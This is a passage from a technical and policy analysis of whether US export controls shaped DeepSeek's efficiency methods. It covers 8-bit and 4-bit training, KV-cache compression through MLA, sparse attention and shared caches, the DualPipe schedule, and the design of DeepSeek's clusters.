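An H800 does twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones. Training speeds up by less than that because some of the work stays in higher precision and scaling values to fit the 8-bit range takes time. On H100s, Nvidia measured speedups of 30 percent for a model with 8 billion parameters and 53 percent for one with 405 billion, using a simpler recipe than DeepSeek's. Nvidia's estimate for DeepSeek's recipe is 38 percent, according to Glenn Lockwood's notes, *low precision training*.

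At that rate, V3's main training run would have taken about 3.7 million H800-hours (75 days) in BF16, instead of 2.66 million (54 days). At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the difference is about $2 million. That is a large share of a $5.6 million budget, but mixture-of-experts saved several times as much.

### Eight-bit training before V3

Micikevicius and colleagues, who worked at Nvidia, Arm and Intel, published their 8-bit formats, called FP8, in September 2022, a month before the first chip controls. Others had been training smaller networks in 8 bits since at least 2019, and *Unit Scaling* (2023) lists several rival formats, including one from Tesla in 2021. Micikevicius and colleagues simulated FP8 by rounding the inputs to 8-bit values and doing the arithmetic in 16 bits. Their 22-billion-parameter language model reached a perplexity of 7.24 in simulated FP8 and 7.21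 in 16 bits. The two versions of their largest model, with 175 billion parameters, were similarly close three-quarters of the way through training.

Nvidia's H100, announced in March 2022, has circuits for FP8 arithmetic. Nvidia's software for using them, Transformer Engine, applied FP8 only to the main multiplications. *FP8-LM* (2023), by Peng, Wu and colleagues at Microsoft, extended it to the gradients, much of the traffic between chips, and part of the optimizer's records, which are running averages of past gradients that help determine each update. Standard 16-bit training uses 16 bytes of memory per parameter for these records, the gradients and the master copy of the parameters. Microsoft's method used 6 bytes and DeepSeek's uses about 12, so Microsoft had reduced this memory further a year earlier.

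Microsoft's model with 175 billion parameters trained 75 percent faster in FP8 than in BF16. Much of that gain came from memory savings, which let each chip process four times as much text at once. With the same amount of text per chip, the speedup was 21 percent. But Peng and colleagues trained the largest model on only 40 billion tokens and the others on 100 billion, while V3 trained on 14.8 trillion. Rounding problems may appear only late in a long run, so Microsoft's results left real doubt about whether FP8 would work for a full-sized model.

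The American startup Inflection AI had largely settled that doubt by November 2023, when it announced a model trained in FP8 on 5,000 H100s (*Inflection-2*). The training took about 10^25 FLOP, three times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3, which came out 13 months later. DeepSeek wrote that it had shown "for the first time" that FP8 training works on an extremely large model, and the survey *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025) calls V3 the first success at industrial scale. Both claims are wrong if scale is measured by compute. V3 may well have been the largest by number of parameters, since Inflection did not publish its model's size. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), by DeepSeek engineers Zhao, Deng and colleagues, makes the narrower and more defensible claim that no large open model had used FP8 for training before.

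DeepSeek's main contribution was a detailed public recipe that worked at this scale. *To FP8 and Back Again* found no earlier FP8 training method that used scaling factors for groups as small as 128 values, and none that used E4M3 in both the forward and backward passes. The paper interpreted DeepSeek's use of custom software as a sign that earlier FP8 methods were not stable enough to save money. In 2025, Nvidia followed DeepSeek's method to train an 8-bit model for comparison.

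The idea of small groups predated V3, however. Researchers had proposed similar "microscaling" formats in 2023, and Nvidia had already announced hardware support for them in Blackwell, the generation of chips after the H100. DeepSeek acknowledged the resemblance to its own method, which it had implemented in software for older chips.

### Chip quality, chip numbers and money

The H800 kept the H100's full 8-bit speed, so its restrictions do not explain the choice of FP8. Nvidia slowed only the chip's 64-bit arithmetic and its links to other chips, as Zhao and colleagues note. Scientific simulations use 64-bit arithmetic, but language models do not.

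Faster arithmetic can make slow links a bigger problem, because communication then takes up a larger share of the time. DeepSeek offset some of this by sending activations to the experts in FP8, which halved the traffic in that direction. The results still came back in BF16, so total traffic fell by only a quarter. Zhao and colleagues also tested a logarithmic 8-bit format that was more accurate than FP8, but dropped it because converting the numbers could add 50 to 100 percent overhead to communication. FP8 therefore eased the load on the H800's slow links somewhat, but its main benefit was faster arithmetic, where the H800 was already as good as an H100.

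A shortage of chips is a better explanation. Zhao and colleagues write that the type of network DeepSeek built could have connected 16,384 chips, but "policy and regulatory constraints" kept it to just over 2,000. This is unusually direct testimony that regulation limited the size of the cluster, although the industry estimate that CSIS relayed puts DeepSeek's total at about 10,000 H800s. With a speedup of 38 percent, 2,048 chips can do the work of about 2,800 running in BF16.

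Labs that were short of money had the same reason to use FP8. *Puro-2B* (2026) describes how a self-described "poor lab" trained a small model on RTX 5090 gaming cards for about $5,090. The lab borrowed V3's block sizes and found that FP8 raised training speed by 36 percent at 1.7 billion parameters, or 34 percent after allowing for a slight loss of quality. The PyTorch project, which develops a widely used AI software library, reported that a 3-billion-parameter model trained in FP8 on a trillion tokens matched a BF16 version. IBM Research planned to use the method to fit more experiments into the same chip budget. The translation company DeepL trained its language models in FP8 on 544 H100s. Cheaper training was attractive to all of these groups even without export rules.

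### Four-bit numbers and the chips that reward them

Export controls matter more at the next lower precision, FP4, which can represent only eight magnitudes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), from Nvidia, describes how to train with this format. Each group of 16 numbers has its own scaling factor. Before some multiplications, the software mixes the numbers in a group so that an outlier's size spreads across its neighbors. It also rounds gradients up or down at random, with probabilities chosen so that the average equals the original value. A gradient of 2.7 has a 70% chance of becoming 3 and a 30% chance of becoming 2, so the errors cancel over many steps.

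Nvidia used this method to train a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, keeping about 16 percent of the main layers in BF16. Its loss was less than 1 percent higher than an FP8 model's for most of the run and slightly more than 1.5 percent higher near the end. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult general exam, the 4-bit model scored 62.58 and the FP8 model 62.62. On coding, the 4-bit model averaged 56.7 against 59.5, a gap Nvidia suspected was partly noise. Rounding degraded the model clearly more than it did in DeepSeek's 8-bit tests. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared 4-bit recipes on medium-sized models and left larger production runs to future work.

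Four-bit storage is more established than 4-bit training. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss with its expert parameters in a 4-bit format. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each of these parameters takes 4.25 bits, including its share of a scaling factor, and the larger model fits on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits per parameter, it would need three such chips.

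DeepSeek did something similar with V4 in 2026, citing OpenAI on how much memory expert parameters take up. It introduced the 4-bit format only after the main training run. In this later stage, the software rounds each expert parameter to FP4, so that the model learns to work with the coarser values, and then converts it to FP8 for the multiplication. The conversion to FP8 loses no further precision, because FP8's wider range can absorb the differences between the scaling factors of small groups of parameters. When V4 serves users, it reads the 4-bit parameters directly, which saves memory and reading time. DeepSeek later stored the KV cache of V4.1-Flash in 4 bits as well.

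The 4-bit expert parameters in DeepSeek's V4 don't speed up its arithmetic. The model multiplies them by 8-bit activations, and DeepSeek notes that existing chips do this no faster than they multiply two 8-bit numbers. Future chips could in theory do it a third more efficiently.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips multiply 4-bit numbers two or three times as fast as 8-bit ones, depending on the chip model, but only when both numbers have 4 bits. The H100, H800, H20 and H200 have no circuits that speed up 4-bit arithmetic. The B200, the standard Blackwell chip for data centers, has an export-control score of about 36,000, so it needed an export license from the start and is well above the ceiling of 21,000 that Washington set in January 2026. A Chinese lab that wanted large numbers of B200s had to rent them abroad or buy smuggled ones.

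Huawei may close this gap with the Ascend 950, whose announced 4-bit speed is twice its 8-bit speed. DeepSeek already uses Ascend chips to run V4.1-Flash for users, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Until chips with faster 4-bit arithmetic are plentiful, the controls make 4-bit training less attractive in China than in the United States. A lab without them can save memory with FP4 but has little reason to accept the extra rounding error during the main training run.

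### How much scarcity explains

Compute scarcity is unlikely to have produced 8-bit training, because the formats predate US export controls and two American companies with H100s used the method well before DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek's small scaling groups came later, but they dealt with outliers that any lab can encounter. Its more precise sums fixed a flaw that American labs' H100s shared. Neither technique compensated for anything the controls had restricted.

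It is less clear whether labs with less compute were more likely to train in FP8. Meta again provides the best evidence that scarcity mattered. It trained Llama 3.1 in BF16, according to Lockwood's notes, although its 16,000 H100s could all do FP8 arithmetic. Meta could forgo a speedup of perhaps 50 percent to avoid the risk of a failed run, while DeepSeek had a stronger reason to take that risk. But Inflection took the same risk earlier, even though it had more than twice as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3, with faster links.

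It is also unclear how common FP8 has become. In September 2025, Nvidia called 8-bit training "widely adopted", while *InfiR2* (2025) still described BF16 as the de facto standard. Nvidia has a commercial interest in its claim because it sells the chips that benefit from 8-bit training, and the largest American labs rarely disclose what precision they use. A shortage of chips probably made DeepSeek more willing to use FP8 for a full-sized model, but a tight budget could have had the same effect. Export controls instead discourage 4-bit training, because the chips that make it worthwhile are among those the United States withholds from China.

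## Attention compression

Mixture-of-experts and low-precision training reduce the computing power needed for arithmetic. Attention compression mainly saves memory by shrinking the KV cache, which a model rereads for every token it produces. Some observers also attribute this saving to the chip shortage. In Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026), Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum, said that Chinese labs found more efficient attention methods "because they had less compute to work with", and that American labs at first used more compute on an inefficient technique.

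### How large the cache gets

An attention layer contains many heads that work in parallel, which lets it gather several kinds of information at once. For every token, each head computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the earlier tokens, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to average the earlier tokens' values.

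The model uses each query only once, so the software does not keep it. The keys and values stay in the cache, and each new token adds

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 counts the key and the value, and the head dimension is the length of each. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers with 128 heads each and a head dimension of 128. If every head had its own keys and values in 16-bit numbers, each token would take up

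2 × 126 × 128 × 128 × 2 = 8,257,536 bytes

or about 8.3 megabytes. The model accepts texts of up to about 128,000 tokens, and the cache for one such text would fill more than a terabyte of memory. A single user would need 14 H100s just to hold it.

Reading the cache is as much of a problem as storing it. A server can read the model's parameters once and use them to produce tokens for many users, but it must read each conversation's cache separately. An H100 reads 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading a terabyte of cache would take about 0.3 seconds for every token.

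### Sharing keys and values between heads

Noam Shazeer, who had led Google's 2017 work on mixture-of-experts, proposed multi-query attention in 2019. All the heads in a layer share one key and one value for each token but keep separate queries, so they can still attend to different tokens. For Llama, this would cut the cache by a factor of 128, to 65 kilobytes per token. Shazeer wanted to speed up text generation, which was slow because chips spent so much time rereading keys and values.

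Sharing on this scale makes the model somewhat worse. In 2023, other Google researchers proposed a compromise, grouped-query attention, in which only the heads within a group share a key and a value. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 8 groups of 16 heads, so the formula has 8 key-value heads instead of 128, and each token takes up 516,096 bytes. DeepSeek 67B, the company's first large model, used the same method in late 2023, more than a year after the export controls began. Its 95 layers and 8 key-value heads come to 389,120 bytes per token.

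Grouped-query attention became the usual choice because it saves a lot of memory and loses only a little quality. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) ranks both sharing methods below standard attention in quality, and *Towards Economical Inference* (2025) attributes the loss to the parameters that sharing removes.

### Multi-head latent attention

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in May 2024. MLA stores a short summary of each token, from which each head computes its own key and value instead of sharing them with other heads.

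In V3, a token enters the attention layer as a list of 7,168 numbers, h. The model multiplies it by a table, D, to get a list of only 512 numbers, c. Each head i then has two more tables, Kᵢ and Vᵢ, which expand c again:

c = D × h

keyᵢ = Kᵢ × c

valueᵢ = Vᵢ × c

Training adjusts all of these tables along with the rest of the model. V3 has 128 heads with a dimension of 128, so the keys and values for one token in one layer come to 32,768 numbers. All of them are computed from the 512 numbers in c, so the cache needs to hold only c. This low-rank compression works well if the heads' keys and values share much of their information, since a short list can then hold most of it.

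Expanding c for every earlier token at every step would take a great deal of arithmetic. The software avoids this by rearranging the multiplication. A head compares its query with a key by multiplying them position by position and adding up the products, and

query · (Kᵢ × c) = (Kᵢᵀ × query) · c

where Kᵢᵀ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The software transforms the query once and then compares it directly with the short lists in the cache. A similar rearrangement takes care of the values.

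Word order complicates this. Most language models encode a token's position by rotating its query and key by an angle that depends on that position, so that comparing one token's query with another's key reflects the distance between them. If DeepSeek rotated the expanded keys, the rotation between the query and Kᵢ would differ for every earlier token, and a single transformed query would no longer work for all of them. DeepSeek therefore computes a separate key of 64 numbers that carries only the position. All the heads share this key, and each head adds the position score to the content score.

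The cache in V3 therefore holds 512 + 64 = 576 numbers per token in each of 61 layers:

576 × 61 × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes

With a separate key and value for each head, V3 would need about 4 megabytes per token, 57 times as much as with MLA. DeepSeek says that MLA performs about as well as standard attention, and *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* says that it performs better. Multi-query attention would have reduced V3's cache further, to 31 kilobytes per token, but it lowers quality. MLA comes close to that size without the loss.

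DeepSeek's V2 report gave a 93.3 percent reduction in the cache compared with DeepSeek 67B, which already used grouped-query attention. People often repeat the figure without that baseline, and MLA accounts for only part of the reduction. With 60 layers and 16-bit numbers, V2's cache takes 69,120 bytes per token, 82 percent less than DeepSeek 67B's. When DeepSeek served the model to users, it also compressed each number to about 6 bits, which brought the cache down to around 26 kilobytes per token and the total reduction to 93.3 percent.

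### From 70 kilobytes to 890 bytes

MLA makes each token's entry smaller, but the model still reads every entry. With V3.2, DeepSeek (2025) added a way to skip most of them, called DeepSeek Sparse Attention. A small component, the indexer, gives every earlier token a score:

score = Σ wⱼ × max(0, qⱼ · k)

Here k is a short key for the earlier token, and the current token supplies several short queries qⱼ and their weights wⱼ. The main attention then reads only the 2,048 tokens with the highest scores, or about one token in 62 in a text of 128,000 tokens. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, but it takes much less compute than full attention because it has few heads and can use 8-bit numbers. Sparse attention doesn't shrink the cache, because a token that the model skips now may matter later.

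DeepSeek added sparse attention to an existing model, using more training compute to make inference cheaper. It first trained the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the full attention weights, then trained the whole model on another 944 billion tokens with the selection switched on. By the usual rule of thumb, this extra training took about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 6 percent of the compute for V3. An experimental version of V3.2 scored four points higher than its predecessor on an independent long-text test, and about the same in a public ranking based on users' preferences.

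For V4, DeepSeek also reduced the number of entries by using two kinds of compressed attention, which alternate from layer to layer. Compressed sparse attention merges the entries for each small block of neighboring tokens into one, using learned weights, and an indexer then selects among the merged entries. Heavily compressed attention merges much larger blocks, which leaves few enough entries for the model to read them all. Both keep separate entries for the most recent tokens, which usually matter most for predicting the next one.

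At one million tokens, V4-Pro uses 27 percent of the FLOP per token and 10 percent of the cache that V3.2 uses, even though V4-Pro has more active parameters. DeepSeek puts the cache at about 2 percent of what a typical grouped-query design would need. Part of the reduction comes from lower precision, since V4 stores most of the cache in 8 bits.

V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, goes further by sharing entries between layers. DeepSeek (2026) took part of the design from YOCO. *You Only Cache Once* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2024), from Microsoft Research and Tsinghua University, proposed YOCO in the same month that DeepSeek released V2. In a YOCO model, the lower half of the layers attends only to nearby tokens or keeps a running summary of fixed size. The output of that half provides one set of keys and values, which every layer in the upper half uses. For a model with 65 billion parameters,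 this cuts the cache by a factor of about 80.

YOCO also reads prompts faster. The upper layers take their keys and values from the middle of the model, so the software can process most of the prompt with the lower half alone. Sun and colleagues cut the time to read 512,000 tokens from 180 seconds to less than six. Their 3-billion-parameter model, trained on 1.6 trillion tokens, did about as well as comparable conventional models. *Universal YOCO for Efficient Depth Scaling* (2026) describes a later version that still keeps a single shared cache.

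DeepSeek's version splits its 40 layers into a lower and an upper half of 20 each. It uses 8 billion active parameters per token when it processes a prompt and 16 billion when it generates text. The first two layers attend only to nearby tokens. The other 18 lower layers form three groups, each sharing one cache with an entry for every two tokens. All 20 upper layers share a single cache with an entry for every token. Together the four caches hold 2.5 entries per token.

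An entry consists of 512 numbers in 4 bits, with an 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 of them, which makes 288 bytes. A key for the indexer adds 68 bytes. The cache therefore takes

2.5 × (288 + 68) = 890 bytes per token

That is 1/437 of the 389,120 bytes that DeepSeek 67B needed. Each layer also keeps uncompressed entries for the latest 128 tokens, but their number doesn't grow as the text gets longer.

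| Model | Attention method | Kilobytes per token | Gigabytes for 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B with separate keys and values for every head | Standard | 8,258 | 1,057 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query | 516 | 66 |
| DeepSeek 67B | Grouped-query | 389 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Grouped-query | 328 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | MLA | 70 | 9 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Compressed, sparse and shared between layers | 0.89 | 0.11 |

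The first row is hypothetical. The last column applies the per-token figure even to DeepSeek 67B, which could not handle texts that long. All the figures assume 16-bit numbers except those for V4.1-Flash, which uses 4-bit storage. That storage reduces its figures by a factor of nearly four, and the design of the attention accounts for the rest of the reduction.

### What other labs did

Several Chinese labs adopted MLA. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen et al., 2026) lists the attention methods in 59 model releases since 2022. Moonshot's Kimi K3 uses MLA in a quarter of its layers, and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 combines MLA with DeepSeek's sparse attention. The delivery company Meituan used MLA in its early LongCat models.

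But not all Chinese labs moved in this direction. Alibaba kept grouped-query attention in Qwen2.5, whose 72-billion-parameter version needs 4.7 times as much cache per token as V3. The startup MiniMax began with a hybrid design that saved memory, went back to grouped-query attention in every layer while the export controls were in force, and later turned to sparse attention. So a shortage of chips did not stop MiniMax from choosing a method that needed more memory.

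Labs outside China found other ways to shrink the cache. The simplest is a sliding window, in which a layer attends only to the most recent tokens and the software discards older entries. This loses distant information, so designers usually keep full attention in some layers. The American model Longformer used sliding windows in 2020, as did OpenAI's GPT-3 in alternate layers. OpenAI's gpt-oss still alternates between full attention and 128-token windows.

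Hybrid models replace some attention layers with recurrent ones, which fold each new token into a summary of fixed size. These layers need no extra memory as the text gets longer, but they can't look up individual tokens. In 2024, Google's Griffin combined recurrent layers with sliding-window attention, and AI21 Labs in Israel released Jamba, which has one full attention layer for every seven recurrent ones. Tan and colleagues count no models that mix attention methods in 2022 and 2023, 9 out of 25 in 2024 and 2025, and 17 out of 27 in 2026. They picked the models by hand, so the trend is more reliable than the exact shares. They conclude that attention designs are becoming more diverse rather than converging on one method.

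The American startup Character.AI, which Shazeer co-founded, came closest to what DeepSeek did later. In June 2024 it announced that it had cut its cache by a factor of more than 20 without making its models worse. It used multi-query attention, gave most layers a sliding window, and let neighboring layers share keys and values, two years before V4.1-Flash shared caches between layers. The company could buy any chip it could afford, but it wanted to lower the cost of serving chatbots to millions of people.

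Burke's contrast between thrifty Chinese labs and wasteful American ones is therefore hard to defend for attention methods. Google invented the two methods that most labs started from, and Character.AI and Microsoft both published large reductions by the middle of 2024. Burke may be right that leading American labs were slower to use sparse attention in their biggest models, but this is hard to check because those labs rarely publish their designs. DeepSeek has a good claim to MLA, since nobody outside China is known to have developed it independently.

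### Mostly a saving on inference

DeepSeek says it chose MLA for "efficient inference" and mixture-of-experts for "economical training", though people often list MLA among the reasons V3 cost so little to train. Training processes all the tokens of a passage at once, so it needs no cache that lasts from one token to the next. V3 does compress its queries to save memory during training, but that is a minor part of the design.

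Attention compression also could not have saved much training compute. Zhao and colleagues put V3's training compute at 250 billion operations per token, for passages of about 4,000 tokens. The rule of thumb, which leaves out the part of attention that grows with the length of the text, gives 222 billion, so that part made up only about a tenth of the total. Removing it entirely would have cut V3's $5.6 million training budget by little more than half a million dollars.

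Attention matters more in training later models. Its computation per token grows in proportion to the length of the passage, and DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 64,000-token passages from the start. At that length, V3's attention would take about 450 billion extra operations per token, twice as many as the rest of V3. Sparse attention reduces this computation enough to make training on such long passages practical.

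Reinforcement learning also makes inference part of training. The model writes many answers to a problem and learns from the ones that score well, so much of the computation goes into generating text. DeepSeek spent only 5,000 of V3's 2.8 million chip-hours on post-training, the stage that includes reinforcement learning. For V3.2, it raised the post-training budget to more than 10 percent of the cost of the main training run, and it named slow attention on long texts as an obstacle both to this training and to serving users. Attention compression is therefore partly a training method in V3's successors, though mostly not in V3 itself.

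### Did it suit the restricted chips?

Attention compression saves memory and memory bandwidth, but U.S. export rules did not yet limit either one in Nvidia's chips when DeepSeek introduced MLA with V2. The H800 has the same memory bandwidth as the H100, and the H20 has more. The United States did not bar sales of high-bandwidth memory to China until December 2024, seven months after V2's release.

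MLA is a poor match for the H20 because it does more arithmetic in order to read less memory. Its attention heads compare their queries with lists of 576 numbers instead of 128. For each earlier token in one layer, V3 reads 1,152 bytes and performs about 279,000 operations, while Llama 3.1 405B reads 4,096 bytes and performs about 66,000. At rated 16-bit speeds, this work takes an H800 0.34 nanoseconds for V3 and 1.22 for Llama. It takes an H20 1.88 nanoseconds for V3 and 1.02 for Llama, because the H20's limit on V3 is arithmetic speed rather than memory bandwidth. MLA's smaller cache would still let an H20 serve more users at once, but it leaves much of the chip's bandwidth, its main strength, unused. MLA works very well on the H800 and equally well on the H100.

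Sparse attention is a better match, since it cuts arithmetic as well as memory reads. By the time DeepSeek developed it, the company had about 30,000 H20s, according to the industry estimate that CSIS relayed. An engineer processing long texts on H20s would have good reason to want it. But DeepSeek measured the savings on H800s, and attention whose computation grows with the square of the text's length takes a lot of computation for long texts on any chip.

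The memory rule may also have given Chinese labs a reason to keep compressing, because it made high-bandwidth memory scarce for Chinese chipmakers. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek chose a 4-bit cache format that doesn't need special circuits, so that the model would run on many kinds of hardware. This shows that DeepSeek was planning for chips other than Nvidia's, but it is only a hint that memory scarcity drove the compression, because wanting to support more hardware doesn't explain why the cache had to be so small.

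### Curiosity, prices and agents

Liang Wenfeng described how MLA began in a July 2024 Chinese interview, which ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* translates. The interviewer had heard that the idea came from a young researcher's personal interest. Liang confirmed that the researcher had been summarizing how attention methods had developed and simply thought of designing an alternative. DeepSeek then formed a team, which spent months getting it to work. Liang added that anyone at the company could use the training cluster without approval.

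By this account, MLA began with curiosity about a research problem, and the company had enough spare compute to let a junior employee pursue it. Founders often tell such stories, and Liang was using the interview to argue that Chinese companies should do original research. He also said that DeepSeek studied new model structures to get stronger models from limited resources. The idea may not have come from scarcity, but scarcity could help explain why managers assigned a team to it.

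The price war among Chinese AI companies followed from V2's low costs, so it cannot have been the reason for MLA. DeepSeek offered V2 at one yuan per million tokens, about a seventieth of the price of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and ByteDance, Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent then cut their own prices. Liang said that DeepSeek had set its price slightly above its costs and that the reaction surprised him. The price war then gave every Chinese lab a reason to make inference cheaper, and probably helped MLA spread.

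The timing also makes a shortage of chips for serving users a poor explanation for MLA. DeepSeek's outages came in early 2025, after R1 had made it famous. It developed MLA earlier, when it had no consumer product and was concentrating on research. The outages may well have influenced V3.2 and V4, since a lab that cannot get more chips can serve more people by reducing the memory each conversation uses. But American labs also had to ration access, and a smaller cache would have helped them in the same way.

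The reasons in DeepSeek's later reports have more to do with how people use models. DeepSeek presents V4's attention as a way to let models reason at greater length and handle long tasks. For V4.1-Flash, it explicitly gives agents as the main reason. Agents work on a task for hours, call tools, and keep adding the results to their text. They read far more than they write, and they return to the same text repeatedly, so DeepSeek keeps the caches on disk for at least 72 hours instead of recomputing them. The company names memory, disk space, data transfer and deployment costs as the bottlenecks.

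These pressures affect anyone who serves long texts, in China or elsewhere, whatever chips they can buy. Sun and colleagues gave much the same reasons for YOCO in 2024. They calculated that a 65-billion-parameter model would need 86 gigabytes of cache for a text of 512,000 tokens, even with grouped-query attention and 8-bit storage, and noted that this exceeds the 80 gigabytes on an H100. Zhao and colleagues write that models' demand for memory grows by more than 1,000 percent a year, while the capacity of fast memory grows by less than 50 percent.

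### How the tests come out

Multi-query attention, which shrinks the cache, dates from November 2019, nearly three years before the export controls. MLA and DeepSeek's sparse attention came after the controls began, but so did comparable work at Google, Microsoft and Character.AI, none of which had trouble buying chips because of US rules. Labs therefore did not need scarcity like China's to want a smaller cache or to find ways of getting one.

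MLA comes closer to supporting the claim that scarcity led to invention than anything in mixture-of-experts or 8-bit training, because it appeared late and no unrestricted lab is known to have found it independently. But the claim also requires the technique to closely match what the export controls restricted, and MLA does not. It saves memory bandwidth, which the controls did not reduce on the H800, and it works badly with the H20's slow arithmetic.

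The use of attention compression doesn't clearly follow chip supply either. DeepSeek has pushed it further than any other lab that publishes its designs, but DeepSeek started with more chips than most Chinese companies. Alibaba worked under the same export rules but kept grouped-query attention in Qwen2.5, and MiniMax returned to it for a time, although grouped-query attention needs much more memory than MLA. DeepSeek's persistence looks more like one research team's specialty than a response that the controls forced on Chinese labs in general.

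The strongest argument that scarcity mattered is that it kept DeepSeek working on attention compression from 2025 onward, when it had millions of users and could not freely add chips to serve them. Such a shortage of inference capacity would explain why V3.2, V4 and V4.1-Flash followed each other so quickly, but not how DeepSeek trained V3 so cheaply.

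## Engineering around slow chip links and Huawei chips

The H800 differs from the H100 mainly in having slower links between chips. Mixture-of-experts, 8-bit training and attention compression mostly save resources that the export controls left intact on the H800. If the controls shaped V3's design, the evidence is most likely to be in how it was engineered around the slower links.

### Where the tokens travel

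Nvidia's NVLink connects the chips inside an AI server, usually eight of them, and a slower network, InfiniBand in DeepSeek's case, connects the servers. The H800's NVLink carries 200 gigabytes per second in each direction, compared with 450 for the H100. (The usual figures of 400 and 900 are totals for both directions.) An InfiniBand card carries 50 gigabytes per second each way, and DeepSeek gave every chip its own card. In practice, Zhao and colleagues got about 160 gigabytes per second from NVLink and 40 from InfiniBand.

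V3's experts are spread across 64 chips in eight servers, so most tokens have to leave their server in every mixture-of-experts layer. Each token is sent as 7,168 bytes of 8-bit numbers and returns as 14,336 bytes of 16-bit numbers. At 40 gigabytes per second, sending it to four other servers and collecting the results takes about 2.2 microseconds. At V3's measured training speed, a chip spends a little over 3 microseconds on the forward computation for one token in one layer. If transfers and computation did not overlap, the chips would be idle about 40 percent of the time. DeepSeek put the ratio of computation to transfer time at roughly one to one, which would leave them idle half the time.

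### How V3 kept its chips busy

DeepSeek dealt with the slow links mainly through a schedule called DualPipe. V3's layers form 16 consecutive stages, each on its own group of chips, and small batches of text pass through the stages as on an assembly line. Each batch goes forward to make predictions, then backward to work out the corrections. Under DualPipe, a chip handles two batches at once, one going forward and one going backward. While the chip computes for one batch, the network carries the other batch's tokens to or from their experts. DeepSeek divided the work on each batch into attention, sending tokens to experts, expert computation and collecting the results, then interleaved these steps so that the transfers took almost no extra time.

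An assembly line also has idle stages at the start and end of each training step. DualPipe shortens this gap by feeding batches in from both ends. Suppose a forward pass takes one unit of time and a backward pass takes two, half of it spent on corrections to the parameters. By DeepSeek's formulas, a chip in a 16-stage line is then idle for 45 units per step under the standard schedule, 15 under a 2023 schedule called ZeroBubble, and 14 under DualPipe. The improvement on ZeroBubble is small, so DualPipe's main advantage is that it hides the transfers. In training runs that Zhao and colleagues measured, this idling took up about 2.1 seconds of each 19.9-second step.

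DualPipe makes each chip store two copies of its share of the parameters. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* cites later work showing that a simpler version could work without feeding data in from both ends.

Moving the data also takes processing power. An H800 has 132 small processors that normally do arithmetic, and DeepSeek set aside 20 of them, or 15 percent, to send, forward and receive tokens. Its engineers wrote parts of the communication software in PTX, an Nvidia language one step above machine code, which let them control how the software used the chip's fast internal memory. This kept the 20 processors from slowing down the other 112.

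DeepSeek also designed the router to reduce traffic between servers. If several of a token's experts are in the same server, the token crosses InfiniBand once and NVLink then passes copies to the right chips. DeepSeek limits each token to four servers, choosing those whose best experts have the highest combined scores. Random routing would spread a token's eight experts over 5.3 servers on average, so the limit cuts InfiniBand traffic by roughly a quarter to a third.

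Finally, DeepSeek did without tensor parallelism, a common way of training large models that splits each multiplication across several chips. This method requires the chips to combine their partial results repeatedly within every layer, which puts a heavy load on NVLink.

### Which links the controls had slowed

The H800's restrictions affected NVLink but not InfiniBand. Zhao and colleagues say the eight InfiniBand cards in each server compensate for the weaker NVLink. But in 2024, when DeepSeek's engineers described their plans for such a server, they called its ratio of cards to chips comparable to that of Nvidia's H100 servers. A company training V3 on H100s would have had the same 50 gigabytes per second between servers, and much the same bottleneck.

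The four-server limit relieves InfiniBand by moving traffic onto NVLink, the link that the controls had slowed, so it is less clearly an adaptation to the H800 than it appears. The H800's NVLink is about 3.2 times as fast as InfiniBand, so it can pass each arriving token to about three experts without causing a delay. V3 needs two per server when it uses four servers. The limit would have been more useful on an H100, whose NVLink could probably handle seven experts, because DeepSeek could have lowered it to two servers and cut InfiniBand traffic further.

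DualPipe also deals mainly with traffic between servers. DeepSeek says it is more efficient than older schedules even when communication is light, and Zhao and colleagues list it among the ways they adapted training to the H800. Both can be true because a good schedule helps on any hardware, but helps more when the links are slow.

The decision not to use tensor parallelism is much more plausibly a response to the export controls. Zhao and colleagues attribute it directly to "limited NVLink bandwidth", which Nvidia had reduced to satisfy the US government. DeepSeek's V3 report also calls the technique "costly" and credits careful memory savings with making it unnecessary. Still, this is the only choice in V3 that engineers traced to the reduced bandwidth.

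Ben Thompson was right that DeepSeek-V3 suits a lab with limited interconnect, but export controls caused only part of that limit. Anyone spreading a model's experts across ordinary H100 servers would have faced the rest.

### A cheaper cluster, before the controls

DeepSeek's engineers had chosen to work with slow links before. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) describes the cluster of 10,000 A100s that High-Flyer built in 2021. It used the PCIe version of the chip, a card that fits into an ordinary server slot. Eight chips shared one network card, while Nvidia's standard server had nine network cards. At first the chips had no NVLink.

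| | High-Flyer's cluster | Cluster of Nvidia's standard servers |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on 16-bit multiplication (trillion operations per second per chip) | 220 | 263 |
| Power per server (watts) | 2,500 | 4,200 |
| Network switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Relative price of servers | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Relative price of network | 350 | 4,000 |
| Relative total price | 11,600 | 23,000 |

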